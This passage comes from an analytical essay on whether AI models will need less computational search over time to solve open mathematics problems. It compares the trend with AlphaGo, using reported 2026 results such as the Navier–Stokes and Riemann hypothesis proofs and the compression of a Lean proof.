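The price also leaves out the training the model needed to find the solutions with so few tokens. People use the same model for many other things, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of the training cost belongs to the ten proofs.

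Tokens are a somewhat better unit. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes in September, according to company figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That many tokens would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million. If Sol's price was 2.5 times lower, $2,000 would buy at most 100 million output tokens, or an average of 10 million for each August problem. On that assumption, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 13,000 times as many tokens as the average August solution.

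In October, most results took only a few hours of thinking. The difference from September is due far more to the choice of problems than to any change in the models. In September, OpenAI targeted some of the hardest problems in mathematics, while the October results were whichever of 4,000 problems the model happened to solve. Comparing the two months therefore gives almost no evidence about whether better models need less search.

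### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI set an internal model, more capable than Astra, to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours later. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

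Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million tokens on average, or 41 a second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century to match their combined output.

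The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* contrasts this use of many agents with one model reasoning at length. In the terms used for Go, the agents' search was extremely broad. But the number of agents doesn't show how broad the search had to be. Most may have contributed nothing to the final proof, or the proof may have combined findings from hundreds. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, so they probably shared at least some of what they found.

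Across all the problems, the agents used about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at Astra's prices. They therefore used more than half of the tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. One of those was the Riemann hypothesis, which a very large search with a stronger model than Astra failed to settle and which remained open until November.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

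OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking for each of the August solutions. These narrations can help mathematicians see where an idea came from, but they may leave out many of the approaches that failed, so they can't be used to measure how much the model searched. Alpöge's note on the Riemann proof is also selective, but it separates what the human contributed from what the model did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length.

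The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. Roughly, his argument puts an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero at all of them.

If the function is a polynomial of degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 points. If it is zero ten times over at each point, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is at x = 3, then each point counts as ten zeros and there are at most 100 points. The higher the number of zeros counted at each point, called the multiplicity, the lower the limit on the number of points.

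This doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers. Mathematicians detect multiplicity in polynomials by differentiating. A polynomial is zero ten times over at a point if it and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. Alpöge writes that detecting multiplicity over the integers would need something like differentiating whole numbers.

The new approach was to look for something else that could do the same job. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem and guided the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. This led the pair to try chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate some multiplicity. For a weighted count of primes over a range of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and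 writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

An idea like this could have come from very good learned judgement or from a long search. AlphaGo's move 37 had a published probability that pointed to search, but Claude's suggestion has no such figure. Alpöge says there were dozens of similar moments but doesn't say how many ideas failed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the work used.

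Human guidance makes the amount of search still harder to judge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that contrasts OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude. An expert who points a model towards the right analogy may save it a huge amount of search, and that saving does not come from the model's training.

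Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released the 722 manuscripts, and ends on 16 November. OpenAI had published what its model found, so Claude and Alpöge could build on it. Published results have long saved mathematicians work, and they can reduce the search a model needs for a new problem even if nobody retrains it.

### Attempts to solve the same problem again

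The best way to test whether training has replaced some of this search is to give the same problem to a later or cheaper model and see whether it solves it with less computation. The model must not have had access to the solution.

Alpöge reported a test of roughly this kind, in which the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's ten August results within a day. This suggests that the reproduced results did not depend on anything unique to OpenAI's unreleased model. However, OpenAI had published the proofs, and even a model that had not read them would have an advantage if it knew which problems had solutions, or that Connes's conjecture was false. The test would support absorption only if Fable also used less search than OpenAI's model, and the time it took doesn't show whether it did.

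MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats an unconfirmed claim, without a source, that the internal version of Astra solved the unit distance problem in about 48% of its attempts. If so, Astra needed about two attempts per solution on average. But another model's solution had been public since May, so Astra may have learned it in training. A separate report, *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000*, puts the original model's computing cost below $1,000. Even if both figures are correct, they don't show that Astra needed less search, because we have no success rate for the original model and no cost for Astra.

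Two groups worked on closely related versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent almost a year on it with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's stronger model then took 88 hours to reach its solution. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

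The pair searched for a year and OpenAI for four days, but this is not a clean comparison between models. These times don't measure computation, since OpenAI ran thousands of agents at once. OpenAI also started after hearing that someone had succeeded. Buckmaster says the two approaches were similar, and asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts that the pair had put into Codex. By Buckmaster's account, the company replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. This leaves open whether the model had learned from the drafts.

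DeepMind's tests of AlphaProof Nexus were better controlled, because they used the same basic loop with stronger and weaker Gemini models. But the weaker models never succeeded, so the tests don't show how much a better model could reduce the search.

The October collection could support a much better test. OpenAI could give its next model the more than 3,600 problems that remained unsolved, with one prompt each and the same limit on thinking, and give the October model an equally long second run. If the new model solved more of them, that would show it used its search better. To test absorption directly, researchers could measure how much thinking a newer model needs to solve the problems that the October model solved. This test would work only if the newer model's training data contained none of the published solutions.

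### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Several independent checkers had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis.

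Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a compact version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both versions prove the same five theorems and passed every check. The 76,000 lines exclude comments and blank lines, so the usual comparison slightly exaggerates the reduction. With those included, the compact version has about 113,000 lines and is about 1/155 the length of the original.

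Very little of the reduction came from deleting unused material. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the original. The rest builds the mathematics the argument relies on, much of which had never been written in Lean. Removing code that the final theorem didn't use would have cut only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled, so Sernau's team had to rewrite the proof.

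The team also posted a more readable edition of 478,000 lines. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that by 27 November contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes to it, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of statements that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort was stuck in a local minimum, where small changes no longer help and only a larger change of approach would make the proof much shorter.

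Like distillation, the short version of the Riemann proof preserves the result of a long search in a much smaller form. Distillation does this by changing a network, but writing the shorter proof did not change the weights of the Claude model that helped to find it. That model would have to search for the proof again if someone deleted both versions, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network would play just as well without any copies of its training games.

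The length of a proof also doesn't measure the search behind it, just as a chess player may think longer about a game that ends in 30 moves than about one that lasts 80. Sernau's team started from a complete proof, so we can learn little from its work about how much search the discovery took. Rewriting the proof took extra computation, but it reduced the computation needed to check it. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, while an ordinary 12-core machine can compile the compact version in an hour or two.

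Training can teach a model to shorten proofs in general. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) train language models to simplify Lean proofs without human examples. This teaches a model to rewrite proofs, which is different from learning to prove the theorems. A future model could also train on the 76,000 lines and then write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis immediately, but that would be recall unless the training also helped it solve other problems with less search.

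## Should proof search be expected to shrink as game search did?

Nobody has published a clean test of whether newer models need less search to solve the same open problems, so forecasts rest largely on the comparison with games. In Go, training enabled a later network without search to nearly match an older program that used search, though the strongest programs still used it. The corresponding question in mathematics is whether a later model will need only minutes for a problem that takes a model days of reasoning today.

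### Five conditions

Five conditions helped training replace some of the search in Go. A program could determine the winner with certainty and little computation. It could play as many practice games as its developers could pay for. Its value network could estimate who was ahead in an unfinished game. It trained on the same game it would later play. Finally, people used the trained network often enough to justify the cost of training it.

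The table compares Go with competition-style problems stated in Lean, like those AlphaProof practised on, and with open research problems.

| Condition | Go | Competition-style problems in Lean | Open research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, certain check of success | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Yes for a proof in Lean, no for a new definition or theory |
| Unlimited practice | Yes, from self-play | Largely, from translated problems and variants | Only through easier substitutes |
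| Usable estimate of partial progress | Yes | Partly | Weak |
| Practice resembles the target | Yes, apart from rare positions | Mostly | Varies, and least for problems that need new ideas |
| Repeated use repays training | Yes | Yes | Not for a single problem, but possibly across many |

Lean's proof checking is almost as certain as the rules of Go, though its code can contain bugs. *Mathematics and AI* (Leslie Ann Goldberg, 2026) links to a post-mortem on one such bug. Running several independent checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann proof, reduces the risk that a bug lets an invalid proof pass.

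Failures are much less informative in mathematics than in Go, where even a lost game helps train the value network. When an attempt at an open problem fails, the statement may be false, the approach may be wrong, or the model may have stopped one step too early.

Partial progress on a proof is hard to judge. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes discussing open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model often failed to answer the question but claimed to have reduced it to a narrower one. Gowers found this promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. In the terms used for Go, the model's value estimates for unfinished arguments were too high. AlphaProof Nexus had the same problem when its failed attempts left the whole difficulty in one unproved step.

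### Reasons to expect less search

Every proof that Lean accepts can become a training example, however much search it took to find. The results of 2026 have added hundreds of solutions to previously unsolved problems. A model trained on these solutions may suggest a useful step early, where its predecessor had to try many others first.

Gowers doubts that this can be learned well from finished proofs, because they are tidied up and don't show how they were found. That is a serious objection for proofs written by people, but AI companies also have their own models' chains of thought, which include the wrong turns. Jang (2026) suggests that reasoning was once hard to learn from ordinary text because the internet contained few good examples of it, and wonders whether this will remain true now that models generate so much. Chains of thought still lack the reliable score for each step that AlphaGo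 Zero got from its search.

The successful proofs also reuse a lot of known mathematics, and a policy can learn to propose techniques that recur. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, divides the AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Gowers notes that experts are often amazed at first, then realise that a suitable specialist could have found the solution with the right small hint. Nature reported that Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared one AI proof to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". Other players can learn such an opening without repeating the search that found it.

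However, this pattern may describe only the problems that models solved first. If models first solve the problems that known techniques can solve, experts will find those techniques in the solutions.

Mathematicians also turn long searches into quick judgements by inventing concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own work in Garside theory, a branch of algebra. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to resolve a classical conjecture, so the effort he put into it helped with more than one problem, as training does.

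Finding a good definition is itself a search, though, and Lean can't check whether a definition is good. Developers could score a definition by how much it shortens the proofs of known theorems, but that would measure only part of its value, since the best definitions also lead to theorems that nobody has stated yet.

AI results may also supply few new concepts. Goldberg says that the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, "doesn't really teach us anything". Physics World reports Bessis's related argument that people can't always follow proofs written for Lean and so gain less insight from them. But these complaints are about human understanding. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to judge positions without producing explanations people could read, and a language model might also learn from a proof people can't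 follow.

### Reasons to expect search to remain

An open problem needs to be solved only once, so extra training aimed at that one problem would rarely reach the break-even point that Jones's Hex results imply.

Developers of a general language model spread its training cost over every problem it attempts and all its other uses. It therefore matters whether techniques can be reused, not whether the same problem recurs. Training can be worth its cost if a technique learned from one problem shortens the search on many others, but not if each hard problem needs an idea that is useful nowhere else.

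The problems that remain open will also tend to be harder. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". The mathematician Terence Tao, as quoted by Willison, warns that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

This selection can make search look less efficient even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems and a 0.1% chance of solving each of 900 others. It tries every problem once, then retries the ones it failed to solve.

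| | Problems attempted | Expected solutions | Attempts per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| Second pass | 909 | 10 | 92 |

The number of attempts per solution rises about eightfold because the first pass removed most of the easy problems. Real collections of problems may be similar. In *Understanding LLM Math Capabilities via Search*, Rybin asks whether models can solve 0.4% of open problems or any problem 0.4% of the time. Rybin thinks the first is closer to the truth but wants more experiments.

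A rising cost per solution is therefore weak evidence against search being absorbed into learned judgement. It is also unclear how closely a problem's difficulty for people matches its difficulty for models. Mathematicians worked on the unit distance problem for 80 years without solving it before a general-purpose model did.

Open problems also lack the steadily improving opponent that self-play provides. One substitute is to train on variants of the problem, as AlphaProof does. A model could also invent its own problems, but it would need a way to distinguish those that lead towards harder mathematics from those that are merely new.

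Feedback also gets slower as problems get harder. In the 2025 Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI researcher Alex Wei estimated that a research problem takes a person about 1,500 hours, roughly 1,000 times as long as an Olympiad problem. Noam Brown added that if a model thinks for 1,500 hours, testing it takes 1,500 hours too. AlphaGo Zero needed about a minute to play a training game (150 moves at 0.4 seconds each), so a single copy could have played about 90,000 games in 1,500 hours. Models may think much faster than people, and developers can run many attempts at once, but developers would still have to wait for each long attempt to finish before learning from its result.

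Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect limits on proof search. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P equals NP, no program, trained or not, can find short proofs efficiently in every case.

But Go on boards of arbitrary size is also extremely hard in the worst case, and networks still learned to play Go well. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel suggests that the problems people care about usually have structure that the worst cases lack. He contrasts them with hash functions, which cryptographers design to scramble their input until no broad pattern remains. A network can learn to judge a Go position because many different continuations lead to the same winner, but a good hash function has nothing similar to learn. Some open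 problems may have equally little structure, and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones do. Even Jang, who is struck by how much search a small network can replace, does not claim that "computational hardness can be ignored".

Some research problems also need very long solutions. Caltech's *AI Program Plays the Long Game to Solve Decades-Old Math Problems* cites a million steps or more, compared with 30 to 40 moves in an average chess game. A solution with a million small steps may require fewer decisions, because a known theorem can replace thousands of steps. The difficulty depends more on how many choices remain and how well the model makes them.

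### Learning which lines to drop

Much of the disagreement is about whether models will learn to abandon unpromising approaches early. Gowers thinks that good mathematicians have a "nose" for this and that the models he had used in August 2026 did not quite have it.

Suppose a proof requires six correct choices in a row, with ten plausible approaches for each. That makes a million possible paths. Someone who could reliably narrow the ten approaches to three would have only 729 to try. For a proof with 20 choices, the totals are 10^20 and about 3.5 billion. Speed is a poor substitute for this judgement, because with ten approaches per choice, a model that can try 1,000 times as many paths gets only three choices further.

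Gowers suspects that models have been under little pressure to prune their searches, because they can draw on so much knowledge and go through so many failed attempts. Their methods may be very inefficient in ways that will show only on deeper problems. If people keep an advantage anywhere, he expects it to be on problems where the search tree is deep and has many branches.

The Jacobian counterexample, which Alpöge found in July 2026 with the help of Claude Fable, is some evidence that models already prune well. Tao called it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", as quoted in benn's *Brute intelligence*. Schneier thinks the model combined learned intuition with a large computational search. Neither account measures how much the intuition and the search each contributed, so the example doesn't show whether the model's judgement matches an expert's.

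Gowers proposes changing the reward during training so that it penalises a model for exploring too many dead ends as well as rewarding it for solving a problem. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours short proofs rather than short searches, so a ten-tactic proof earns the same reward whether the search finds it on the first attempt or the millionth. A penalty on dead ends would have to be mild, or the model might learn to avoid unusual ideas. CURIO, by contrast, got better results on most of its test problems by rewarding curiosity.

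It would be hard to tell whether such training had worked, because a surprising idea may come from good judgement or from an obscure paper in the training data. Gowers suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature, and checking what the problems they solve have in common.

Jang noticed a similar weakness while using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help rebuild AlphaGo. The models ran experiments well but were poor at choosing the next one or reconsidering a line of work that was failing. Those models are no longer the newest, and Jang thought stronger ones might not have the problem. Rybin reports that Brown and Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, both think language models can learn research taste. Rybin agrees, and thinks the challenge is mainly to design the right training signal.

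### Less search per problem, more search in total

Later models could need less search for today's problems while total search keeps growing. In his 2026 lecture slides, Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a fall by a factor of 10,000. He also sees room to push test-time compute much further. If the lower price led people to take on problems that need 100,000 times as much computation, they would spend ten times as much as before.

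Brown's price forecast covers more than search, since cheaper chips and models would also reduce the cost. But the history on his slides fits the second forecast well. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the company's 2025 Olympiad model for hours, while current systems can run for days or weeks. The models improved throughout this period, and people used the improvement to attempt longer tasks. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that language models' performance "increasingly depends" on test-time computation, which is the opposite of what the replacement claim implies.

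The Navier–Stokes proof followed the same pattern. In the 2025 interview, Wei described the Millennium Prize Problems as "still very far away", but OpenAI's agents solved one of them little more than a year later. Wei was right that such problems would need far more thinking, since the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens.

Jang's written forecast leans towards networks absorbing search. He imagines that, with suitable training, models could do more of their sequential reasoning across the layers of a single pass. The network's fixed depth would still limit this. He also thinks lookahead may return to language models, which suggests that he does not expect search to disappear.

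Mathematicians disagree more about how far the models will get than about how much they will search. Gowers thinks models will probably acquire the abilities they lack "quite soon". He had already raised his estimate of the models in May, after one produced PhD-level research in about an hour (Gowers, 2026, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*). Goldberg expects AI solutions to dominate mathematics for about 20 years. After that, she expects further progress to depend on key ideas from people, which she doubts AI will ever be able to supply.

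If Goldberg is right, both more training and more search will eventually stop helping with the problems that remain. She states this as a belief and does not say what would prevent a model from finding such ideas. She also says that she did not predict the recent results or believe in them until she saw them herself in July 2026. This is a reason to be cautious about any 20-year forecast, including more optimistic ones.

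Tao's published comments are about the work surrounding proof search. According to Dahlgren in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Tao argued in April that the bottleneck had moved from generating proofs to digesting them. Patel's interview with Tao includes a chapter titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". If people stay involved, their guidance will continue to replace some of the search.

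Whether total search ever falls depends partly on what people want from mathematics. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a view of progress as working through a checklist of major problems with a view of mathematics as open-ended. A checklist would eventually run out, and later models could solve everything on it with little search. In an open-ended subject, people can respond to better models by asking harder questions, whereas Go's rules and board have stayed the same.

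Some mathematicians already recommend this response. Braverman argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that once machines can overcome technical barriers on demand, deciding which questions are worth pursuing becomes a central part of a mathematician's job. François Charles, head of mathematics at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, expects some obstacles to fall and concludes that "we need to be more ambitious" (quoted in Japan Today, *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*).
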